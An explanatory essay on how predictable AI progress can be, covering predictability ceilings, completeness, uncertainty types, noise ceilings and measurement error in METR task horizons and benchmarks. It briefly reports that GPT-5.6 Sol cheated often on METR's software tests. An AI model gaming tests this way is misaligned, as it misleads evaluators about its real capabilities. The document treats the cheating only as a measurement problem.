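# How predictable AI progress can be, and how experts' forecasts are used to estimate the limit

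## What a limit on predictability means

The limit on the predictability of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the highest accuracy any forecaster could achieve with the evidence available at the time. Researchers, companies and governments forecast AI progress by surveying experts, extending past trends and running forecasting contests. All of these forecasts turn out somewhat wrong. Part of the error occurs because forecasters overlook evidence or reason badly from it, and better forecasters could remove that part. The rest would remain for any forecaster, because no evidence available at the time pointed to what happened.

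In 2021, contestants in a forecasting contest predicted the best score that any AI system would reach a year later on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers.) The best score was 50.3%, which, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), fell in the far tail of the distributions they had predicted. The miss alone does not show whether mathematical ability in AI was unpredictable. Perhaps a better forecaster, reading the same research papers, would have expected something close to 50%. Or perhaps nobody could have come near it, and the contestants' only real mistake was to be too sure of themselves. To choose between these explanations, one has to know how good the best possible forecast could have been, and that question has no answer until one specifies several other things.

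### Scoring forecasts, and what AI forecasters predict

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, which measures how widely the quantity spreads. R-squared is the share of the variance that a set of forecasts accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the forecasts' mean squared error to the variance. Perfect forecasts have an R-squared of 1, and always forecasting the mean gives an R-squared of 0. The lead time of a forecast is the time between when it is made and the date it is about.

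Forecasters give probabilities for events that either happen or don't, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

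Even a perfect forecaster does not get a perfect Brier score. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a formal definition of how predictable AI systems are, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.21. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25. Complete knowledge of the coin therefore improves the expected score by 0.04.

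Forecasters of AI capabilities mostly use benchmark scores and two quantities that researchers compute from many test results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models come so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by putting results from 41 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model stands higher if it does better on harder benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to past results, which converts an index value back into an expected score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on its own scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

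The other quantity is the task horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it for software tasks, measuring a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. METR publishes and updates its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. However, METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

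### The predictability ceiling

Let Y be the outcome, say next year's best score, and let I be the information set: everything a forecaster is allowed to know when making the forecast. E[Y|I] is the average outcome given that information, and it is also the best single number to name if squared error is the penalty. Var(Y|I) is the spread of outcomes that the information leaves open. A standard identity in probability theory then splits the variance of the outcome:

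Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|I]) + E[Var(Y|I)]

Var(E[Y|I]) measures how much the best forecast varies as the information I changes. E[Var(Y|I)] is the average variance of Y around that forecast, which is the irreducible error for anyone who has only I. The predictability ceiling, Var(E[Y|I]) divided by Var(Y), is the highest R-squared that a forecaster with information I can expect.

Suppose a laboratory has just finished a large training run, and such runs work half the time. Next year's best score will average 70 points if the run worked and 50 if it failed, and in either case other chance events will spread the score with a standard deviation of 10. An employee who knows how the run went will forecast 70 or 50. Those forecasts have a variance of 100 and the chance events add another 100, so she can explain half of the total variance, and her ceiling is 50%. An outsider who doesn't know how the run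 went can do no better than forecast 60 every time, so his ceiling is zero, even though he is forecasting the same score. Quoting the ceilings as percentages can make this gap sound larger than it is in points. Her typical error is 10 and his is about 14, so explaining half of the variance removes less than a third of the typical error.

Variance is the measure for squared error, and other penalties have corresponding measures. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) uses logarithmic loss, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Under this loss, the largest possible improvement over an uninformed forecast equals the mutual information between the future outcome and the information set, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Catt calls this forecastability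 and, as with the ceiling, defines it only for a declared information set and a stated lead time.

### Why there is no single ceiling

More information can raise the limit on predictability but cannot lower it. Catt derives from a standard theorem that summarising an information set, or discarding part of it, cannot increase forecastability. In AI, the differences between information sets are large. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked inside the AI company Anthropic, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most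 useful. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in an earlier document, while METR reached 1.9 on the company's benchmark index because it counted models that the public had not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

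At least three groups (Anthropic's staff, METR's visitors and everyone else) were forecasting the same thing from different information, so each has its own limit on how accurate its forecasts can be. This doesn't show that the insiders actually forecast better. METR said that its understanding of what might slow progress over the next 12 months had changed several times during the visit, and that it had no confidence in its conclusion that nothing important would slow it.

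Lead time affects the ceiling just as much. For a textbook process in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous value plus fresh noise, Catt gives the ceiling h periods ahead as φ raised to the power 2h. With φ at 0.95, the ceiling is 90% one period ahead, 36% ten periods ahead and under 5% thirty periods ahead. With φ at 0.3, it is 9% one period ahead and below 1% two periods ahead. The decline need not be steady. In Catt's example of a series with a twelve-step cycle, today's value alone is almost no help in predicting the value six steps ahead, but it accounts for more than half of the variance twelve steps ahead.

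These series keep returning to a fixed average, but AI indicators do not; the best benchmark scores, for example, climb. Catt can draw a single curve of forecastability against lead time only for a process whose statistical properties stay the same over the years. When those properties change, the ceiling depends on the date as well as the lead time, so a one-year ceiling estimated from 2019 to 2024 data may not hold in 2027.

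How predictable an outcome is also depends on how the question is worded. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) gives the example of asking whether somebody will have a child instead of when. Similarly, forecasters might be almost certain that some AI system will master a benchmark by 2030 but unable to name the month. Definitions matter even more where the measurement is in dispute. When METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that its estimated task horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how the cheating was counted (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, 2026). The same forecast could therefore be right under one counting rule and wrong by a factor of more than twenty under another. METR considered none of the values reliable. Smaller changes occurred when METR re-estimated 14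 models on a larger set of tasks, with most of the new values falling within the old confidence intervals (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast the dates of AI milestones and became an audit of why that attempt failed. It argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is precise enough to check and the observations along the way are comparable with one another. It adds that the public evidence about a well-defined target can still be too patchy to forecast from. The choice of what to forecast also matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that METR's task horizon measures performance on tidy test problems, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. If he is right, a forecaster might predict the METR series well and still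 know little about how useful AI will be in an office.

The reference distribution, the range of outcomes that supplies Var(Y), is the choice most often overlooked. For July temperatures in one town, it is all the Julys on record. AI history happens only once, so there is no collection of other 2027s from which to compute a variance. The analyst has to assume one, and that assumption can largely determine the estimate of predictability. For example, suppose an index rises by an average of 15 points a year, and a forecaster's one-year-ahead forecasts miss with a standard deviation of 5 points. If she is tested on the level of the index at dates scattered over six years, most of the variance comes from the trend, and her R-squared is about 96%. If she is tested instead on the yearly gains, and these vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, her R-squared is 31%, even though her misses are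 the same size.

Saturation produces the same effect when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) had AI models forecast future benchmark scores, and their forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, bunched just under the maximum. If the actual scores bunch there too, everyone's errors will be tiny, but so will the variance left to explain, so a low R-squared would not indicate bad forecasting. Analysts may also take Var(Y) from the spread of outcomes that today's experts consider possible. That spread already reflects public information, so the ceiling covers only what further information could add.

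### Completeness: how near a forecaster is to the ceiling

An R-squared of 12% sounds poor. Whether it is poor depends on the ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the point with two domains: a model that calls the direction of stock prices correctly 55% of the time is a striking success, and one that does so for the movement of the Earth is a failure. They propose to measure a model by the error it removes as a share of the error that anyone could remove with the same inputs:

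completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is that of some deliberately simple rule, such as guessing at random or always naming the average.

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coins in equal numbers, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, and each coin is labeled with its kind. The naive forecast is always 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who fully uses the labels says 70% or 30% and scores 0.21. A timid forecaster who reads the labels but says 60% or 40% scores 0.22. She has removed 0.03 out of a possible 0.04, so her forecasts are 75% complete. Her R-squared is 12%, and the ceiling is 16%.

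The ratio can change how good a theory looks. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people value lotteries, was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large on its own. The best model they tried for the mistakes people make when they imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. When a model is nearly complete, a cleverer model with the same inputs will gain little, so researchers do better to look for new inputs. A model that is far from complete leaves room for improvement with the existing data, which contain patterns nobody has used. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, draws the same practical lesson for forecasting: a richer information set raises the limit, a better method brings forecasts closer to it, and no method is worth investing in at lead times where the limit is near zero.

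Calculating the completeness ratio requires an estimate of the irreducible error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a method they call Table Lookup. They group observations that have identical inputs, make the best single prediction for each group, and measure the error on data they had held back. This works when many observations share the same inputs, as they do when hundreds of people value the same lottery. It does not work for AI progress, because each period, such as the autumn of 2026, has its own combination of models, chips, prices and laws, so every row of the table would hold one observation. Past forecasts are therefore enough to compute the ratio's numerator for AI progress, but the denominator has to come from indirect evidence and assumptions.

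### Chance and ignorance

Discussions of unpredictability commonly divide uncertainty into chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a six-sided die of which only three faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, one in three is a fair estimate of the probability of rolling a star, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. That range is due to ignorance, and anyone could eliminate it by turning the die over to see the other faces. The roll would still be random, so if the die had two stars, for example, no forecaster could expect a Brier score below 0.22.

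Lohn holds that ignorance accounts for by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI risk. The claim does not transfer directly to AI progress, because it concerns catastrophes, which have no series of past cases to study, whereas benchmark scores do have a record. If something similar were true of AI progress, though, a forecaster with more information could avoid much of the present error.

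Yan and Rahal, who study social outcomes, argue that nobody can know how much of a forecast's error is due to chance. They divide the error into four parts: a model that gets the relationship wrong, a badly measured outcome, inputs that were badly measured or missing, and chance. Researchers can observe only the total. To isolate chance, they would have to record every relevant fact perfectly and recover the true relationship exactly, and they would have no way to check that they had done so. Yan and Rahal also point out that predictions of how people's lives would turn out were weak when researchers made them from ordinary social surveys, but that newer work using administrative records, and even essays people wrote as children, has begun to reach high accuracy. The earlier results therefore reflected a limit of the surveys rather than a limit on how well people's lives can be predicted.

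Another objection is that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself unclear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) shows that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" for several quantities that generally differ, including the randomness in the data a model learns from, the randomness in the data used to test it, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, describes one set of experiments in which the standard estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations of 0.8 or more under all twelve methods, even though they are meant to measure different things. The post also discusses the view of the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.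 For example, a chatbot's uncertainty about what its user meant is irreducible if it must answer immediately, but reducible if it can ask a follow-up question. Uncertainty about the result of a rival's unfinished training run can likewise be classed as either.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty becomes exact once one has specified the penalty for error, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for gathering more data. The irreducible part is the uncertainty that would remain after gathering endless new data under that policy. Because nobody has endless data, they say it is more useful in practice to estimate how much a finite amount would reduce uncertainty.

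The predictability ceiling survives these objections because it is a weaker claim. It is defined relative to a fixed information set, I. An error counts as irreducible if no reasoning from I could have removed it, whether the cause was chance or information that existed but was unavailable. Yan and Rahal come close to conceding this point. They insist that statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets", and they allow researchers to discuss, tentatively, how predictable things are with current data and technology.

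Their argument still has some force. Even with the information set fixed, nobody knows the true E[Y|I], and a forecaster who has used every public fact about AI cannot be certain that she has used them all well. The limit is well defined, but it is very hard to measure for a history that happens only once.

### What success and failure show

Forecasting records can still put a lower bound on the limit of predictability, but not an upper bound. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that when researchers use a machine-learning algorithm as their benchmark, it may fall short of the best achievable prediction by an unknown amount, so its performance is only a lower bound. The same is true of human forecasters. If a forecaster earns an R-squared of 40% on questions whose answers she could not have known, the ceiling is at least 40% for her information set and for anyone who knows everything she knows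 and more. If she earns zero, the ceiling could be zero, or it could be 90% and she failed to make use of the information she had. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly notes that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method or more thought reveals a pattern.

The accuracy that experts achieve is only a lower bound on how predictable AI progress can be, so a poor forecasting record does not show that the limit is low.

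The rule applies only if the forecaster's success isn't luck. Among a thousand forecasters, someone will have a good record by chance, and twenty correct forecasts about AI may be little more evidence than one if a single upward trend decided them all. The bound also holds only for the reference distribution used to calculate the score. The forecaster who scored 96% on levels and 31% on yearly gains has not shown that 96% of anything other than levels is predictable. The bound applies only to the period of the record, since a change in how developers build AI systems could lower the limit on predictability the following year.

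Showing that the limit on predictability is low requires evidence such as repeated measurements in which the same model gets noticeably different scores, since no forecaster can predict the noise in a test. The 2021 forecasting contest on MATH provides no such evidence. Its contestants gave the eventual score very little probability, which shows that they were overconfident or misinformed, but not how well someone else could have predicted the score with the same information.

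## What repeated measurements show about noise

Researchers use repeated measurements to estimate a noise ceiling, which is the best score a perfect model could reach when the measurements are noisy. The noise ceiling is an upper bound on predictability, because a forecaster faces the same noise and usually doesn't know the true value either. In practice, estimates of the noise ceiling are often poor, either because there are too few repeats or because the repeats differ in ways that matter.

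### Leaving out one participant

Neuroscientists test computer models of the brain against recordings that vary from one occasion to the next, so they need to know how well a perfect model would do. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, participants heard 165 sounds while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For each participant, the researchers made a table of how much the brain's response differed between each pair of sounds. They then estimated the noise ceiling by a leave-one-out procedure:

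1. Set aside one participant's table.
2. Average the tables of all the other participants.
3. Correlate that average with the table set aside.
4. Repeat this for every participant and take the mean of the correlations.

The average of the other participants substitutes for a perfect model, but it still contains some of their noise, so the correlation is a little lower than a perfect model would achieve. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* pairs this lower bound with an upper bound, the score of the table that best fits all the participants at once. No model can beat that table on the same data, but its score is too high because the table is also fitted to the participants' noise. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) simulated data from a known true model, and that model's score fell between the two bounds, as expected.

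*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how far noise ceiling estimates fall from the true ceiling. If the true response and the noise have equal variance, a perfect model would correlate 0.71 with one participant's recording, an R-squared of 50%. With ten participants, the formulas give 0.67 when each recording is compared with the average of the others (leave-one-out), and 0.74 when the average includes that recording. With four participants, the two estimates are 0.61 and 0.79. Both get closer to 0.71 as the number of participants grows.

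This works only if everyone's brain responds in the same way apart from noise. If each participant's true response instead has a correlation of 0.8 with the group average, both estimates settle at 0.57, however many people take part. The procedure treats lasting differences between people as noise, but a model fitted to each person separately could predict those differences and score above the supposed ceiling. In simulations with differing participants, Maier and colleagues found that the estimate meant as an upper bound fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight participants. They also found that simulations with different true ceilings could produce the same estimates, so the true ceiling could not be worked out from the estimates alone.

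Noise shared across repeats causes the opposite error. If slow scanner drift affects several recordings in the same way, every estimator includes the drift in the brain's response and overestimates the ceiling.

When participants differ, Maier and colleagues recommend treating the estimate only as a lower bound on the noise ceiling. A lower bound can still help a neuroscientist avoid exaggerating a model's shortcomings, but it can't show that something is unpredictable, because the true ceiling could be anywhere above it.

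### Three opinions per text

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a case with very few repeated measurements. Programs that name the emotion in a short text make some unavoidable errors because people disagree about the right answer. The best a program can do is name the label that most people would choose. Its irreducible error on a text is then the share of people who would choose a different label.

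The dataset, GoEmotions, has an average of only 3.4 annotators per text. Suppose 70% of people would call a text angry and 30% would call it sad. Three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and a simple count will then show no disagreement. Otherwise they will split two to one, and the minority share will be a third. The average estimate of the irreducible error is therefore 21%, although the true value is 30%.

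Statisticians can correct for this bias in several ways, which produce very different estimates. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, Inoshita estimated an irreducible error of 25.8% by simple counting and 39.1% by a Bayesian method that allows for disagreement the annotators happened not to show. The program being tested had an error rate of 38.8%. It could therefore still improve by up to 13 percentage points according to the first estimate, but its error rate was already slightly below the minimum implied by the second.

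Inoshita divides the irreducible error by the program's actual error, so a result of 1 would mean no room for improvement. The ratio ran from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether Inoshita first tried to remove the annotators' mistakes. A ratio above 1 is impossible if the ceiling is right, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate has gone wrong. The only claim that held up under all the checks is that at least about 33% of the program's error is irreducible. This claim applies only to these annotators and to a program that sees only the text. A program that could also hear the writer's voice, for example, might do better.

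More annotators would narrow the gap between the low and high estimates. In a dataset with 8.5 annotators per text, the gap was about half as wide as in one version of GoEmotions. AI progress as a whole has only one history, so an estimate of how predictable it can be rests on even less data than three annotators provide.

### Rerunning the same world

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) uses simulated reruns because real ones weren't available. It examines how well anyone could predict the size of a Twitter cascade, the number of times other users pass on a post, using only facts available before the post appeared.

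The study began with real data from 852 million tweets containing links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. Its models were fitted to the first three weeks of data and tested on the last. The best model reached an R-squared of 42%, or 48% on tweets with complete information, compared with about 34% in earlier work. Information about the content explained less than 5% of the variance, even when it included how well the same link had done before. The user's past success alone explained nearly as much as all the predictors combined.

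Adding more facts barely improved the predictions, which Martin and colleagues took as a sign that most of the remaining error was chance. But an unrecorded cause would produce the same pattern. The 48% measures how well the forecasts did, so it shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

To find an upper bound on predictability, researchers built an artificial network of 7 million users. Each item in it had a fixed infectiousness, the average number of people each recipient would pass it on to. They chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and ran every combination 1,000 times, making 8 billion cascades. The variance among runs with the same starting user and infectiousness is the irreducible error for a forecaster who knows both exactly.

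When all items were equally infectious, at a level that produced cascades of the same average size as real ones, this forecaster could reach an R-squared of about 93%. Before they began, the cascades differed only in who started them, and a user with millions of followers predictably reaches more people than a user with fifty. When infectiousness varied between items by just 15%, the maximum R-squared fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew each item's infectiousness exactly.

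Some unpredictability remained because each sharing decision is still a matter of chance even when its probability is known. From the same start, an item can spread widely if a user with a huge following passes it on early, or die out if that user ignores it. Martin and colleagues suggest that varied infectiousness makes this worse because it produces more highly infectious items, whose cascades are larger and less predictable. In a standard textbook model of spreading, if each recipient passes an item to 0.5 further people on average, cascades have an average size of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. At 0.8, the average size is 5 and the standard deviation is 10.

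Imperfect knowledge lowers the limit further. Martin and colleagues again made all items equally infectious, at a level of 0.3, but gave the forecaster only a noisy estimate of that level. As the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value, the R-squared fell from 80% to below 60%.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit for real cascades is probably not far from the 48% they achieved. Their simulations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the team made every simulated sharing decision random, which ruled out perfect prediction from the start. Real users share things for reasons, such as being bored at work, and a forecaster who knew those reasons could do better. The simulations do show that small random events can make the outcome of a large system hard to predict, even for someone who knows exactly how it works and what state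 it started in.

### Why AI history has no reruns

Unlike a benchmark test, a year of AI progress can't be repeated. The closest substitute is several laboratories reaching the same level separately. Of the five models that METR added to its chart of task horizons between 20 July and 30 September 2025, four models from three companies had similar results. On METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon was 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, 114 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 122 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 138 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These differences are well within measurement error.

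The agreement would be good evidence that chance has little influence on when AI systems reach a given level if these companies had worked in isolation, but they read the same research papers, hire one another's staff and copy methods that work. If one finds a better training method by luck, the others soon use it, and all their models improve together. An analyst comparing the companies would then see close agreement in the timing of an advance that nobody could have predicted. This is the same error as when brain recordings share a drift in the scanner, and it makes AI progress look more predictable than it is.

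Comparing laboratories can also make progress look less predictable than it is. One company may lag behind another for an obvious reason, such as having fewer chips. A forecaster could allow for that, but an analyst who treated every difference between laboratories as noise would count the gap as unpredictable. METR concentrates on notable releases, so a laboratory that had fallen behind by chance might be missing from the comparison, which would make progress look more predictable than it is. Because errors are possible in both directions, agreement between laboratories gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on predictability.

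Repeated measurements of AI can show how noisy the tests are, but not how much chance affects progress itself.

### The error in a benchmark score

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, has 43 problems in its current version. Suppose a model solves half of the problems on a test of that size. If the 43 problems are a random sample of all the similar problems that could have been on the test, the standard error of the score is

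√(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.076

or about 7.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on such problems would run from about 35% to 65%.

A forecast of next year's score on the same test is subject to less noise because the problems will not change, but the model may still solve a problem in one run and fail it in another. For tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 43 problems divided in the same way, and the model had even odds of solving each one in the mixed third, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Averaging six runs would reduce this to 1.8 points, too little to explain a ten-point forecasting error.

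Task horizons have much larger errors. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower end, or 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.54 doublings.

Now suppose a forecaster is predicting the measured horizon of a similar model before its release, and that the best available information leaves the true horizon uncertain with a standard deviation of one doubling. Further information could at most remove all of this uncertainty and leave only the measurement error. The share of the variance that could be explained is

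1² / (1² + 0.54²) = 0.78

so no forecast of the measured value could explain more than about 78% of its variance. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. It includes the interval for Opus 4.5 on METR's older and smaller set of tasks (110 to 1,268 minutes) and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours).

| Uncertainty about the true horizon | Opus 4.5, old tasks (error 0.90 doublings) | Opus 4.5, new tasks (error 0.54) | Opus 4.6 (error 0.95) |
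|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 24% | 47% | 22% |
| One doubling | 55% | 78% | 53% |
| Two doublings | 83% | 93% | 82% |

Noise matters most for forecasts with short lead times, when the true value is already fairly certain. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every few months, so forecasters looking several years ahead are usually unsure of the true horizon by much more than two doublings, and noise in the tests explains little of their error. Better measurement can also raise the limit. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and revised or removed some of the old tasks. The resulting narrower interval raises the limit for Opus 4.5 from 55% to 78% in the middle row of the table.

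### Errors that models share

The 78% is too low in one respect. METR points out that its intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas successive models mostly face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI models unusually well, every model's measured horizon will be too long. A forecaster who extends the past measurements will unknowingly include that error, so it does not limit how well anyone can forecast later measurements.

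When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on its original tasks with both the old and the new software, which gives a rough idea of how much noise remains when the tasks stay the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 and 59 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was 289 and 270. GPT-4o had the largest proportional gap, at 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. The five pairs imply an error of about a quarter of a doubling per measurement. With an error that small, the limit in the example rises from 78% to about 94%. But five models is a small sample, and some of the gaps reflect the software rather than noise, because METR found that two of the models did better with the old software.

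Part of the error from the choice of tasks differs from model to model. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the calculation leaves out public tasks. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. Forecasters could not have learned of this strength from earlier models' results. For a model like Opus 4.5, the limit in the example is therefore probably between 78% and 94%.

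Other errors come from the way METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter, which can raise the 50% horizon. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

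The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest estimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. One way to correct for this reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

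A constant bias of this kind would not harm forecasts of the measured value. But these biases grow as models approach the longest tasks in the set, so they can change the apparent rate of progress. METR may also correct errors. In March 2026 it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. A forecaster of the published figures would have needed to predict the correction as well as the progress.

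### When a benchmark stops measuring

A benchmark becomes noisier as models approach its hardest problems. When METR first measured Opus 4.5 in December 2025, it said it did not believe the upper end of its own interval, which exceeded 20 hours. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's statement that it had too few long tasks to rule out such high values. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

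The same thing happened with a different set of tasks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures how long a task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came so close to solving every task that the estimate of its 50% horizon ran from 8 minutes to an hour, almost three doublings. The measurement was still precise enough to test an earlier forecast by the same researchers. Their median prediction was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the whole range is already above that.

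Cheating can cause even larger errors. An evaluator who catches a model cheating can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, this choice moved the estimate by about 4.6 doublings, more than eight times the standard error for Opus 4.5. Running the model again would not settle which option to use, because that depends on what should count as success.

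Repeated runs also fail to reveal faults in the test itself. If a test of 50 problems has five wrong answers in its answer key, a perfect mathematician will score 90% every time, which makes the test look reliable. Correcting the key then raises the score even though the mathematician has not improved. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

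SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, had faults that pushed scores in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That means even a perfect programmer might have failed about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores without making them better at programming. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. A forecaster could have predicted the scores accurately for years by extending their trend, but some of that accuracy would have come from predicting the effects of these faults.

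## Estimating the limit from past trends

Extending past trends is the simplest way to forecast AI progress, and the errors of such forecasts are evidence of how predictable progress is. To measure the errors, an analyst fits a trend to the data up to some past date, extends it, and compares her forecasts with what happened. She repeats this with later dates and records the size of the errors at each lead time.

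Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on past data. Like any forecasting record, the result gives only a lower bound on predictability. For an upper bound, the analyst needs a model of how the quantity being forecast changes from year to year, so that she can calculate the error that would remain even if she used the data perfectly. If the model is wrong, the upper bound may be wrong too.

### Why a close fit to the past says little

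Researchers often report the R-squared of a line through past data. This measures how well the line fits the same points used to choose it, not how well it forecasts new ones. It also tends to be high for anything that rises over time, because the trend accounts for most of the variance.

A straight line can fit an index's past values closely even when nobody could predict whether next year's gain will be above or below average. If yearly gains average 15 points and vary purely by chance with a standard deviation of 6, a line through seven yearly values will typically have an R-squared of about 98%.

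A straight line can also fit real data closely when the pace of progress has nearly doubled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines meet at 8 April 2024, where the slope changes from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Together they account for 96.5% of the variance (the R-squared). Epoch AI does not give the R-squared of a single straight line, but the other statistics it reports imply about 94%.

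### The error of a random walk with drift

The random walk with drift is a common model for a quantity that climbs irregularly. Each year the quantity changes by the same average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so each year's change starts from the level the quantity reached the year before.

Let μ be the drift. A forecaster doesn't know it, so she uses m, the average of the last T yearly changes, and predicts that the quantity will change by h × m over the next h years. Her error will be

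error = (sum of the next h shocks) + h(μ − m)

If the shocks are independent and each has variance s², the sum of h of them has variance hs². The average of T past changes misses the true drift with variance s²/T, and multiplying that miss by h multiplies its variance by h². Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two variances add up:

error variance = s²(h + h²/T)

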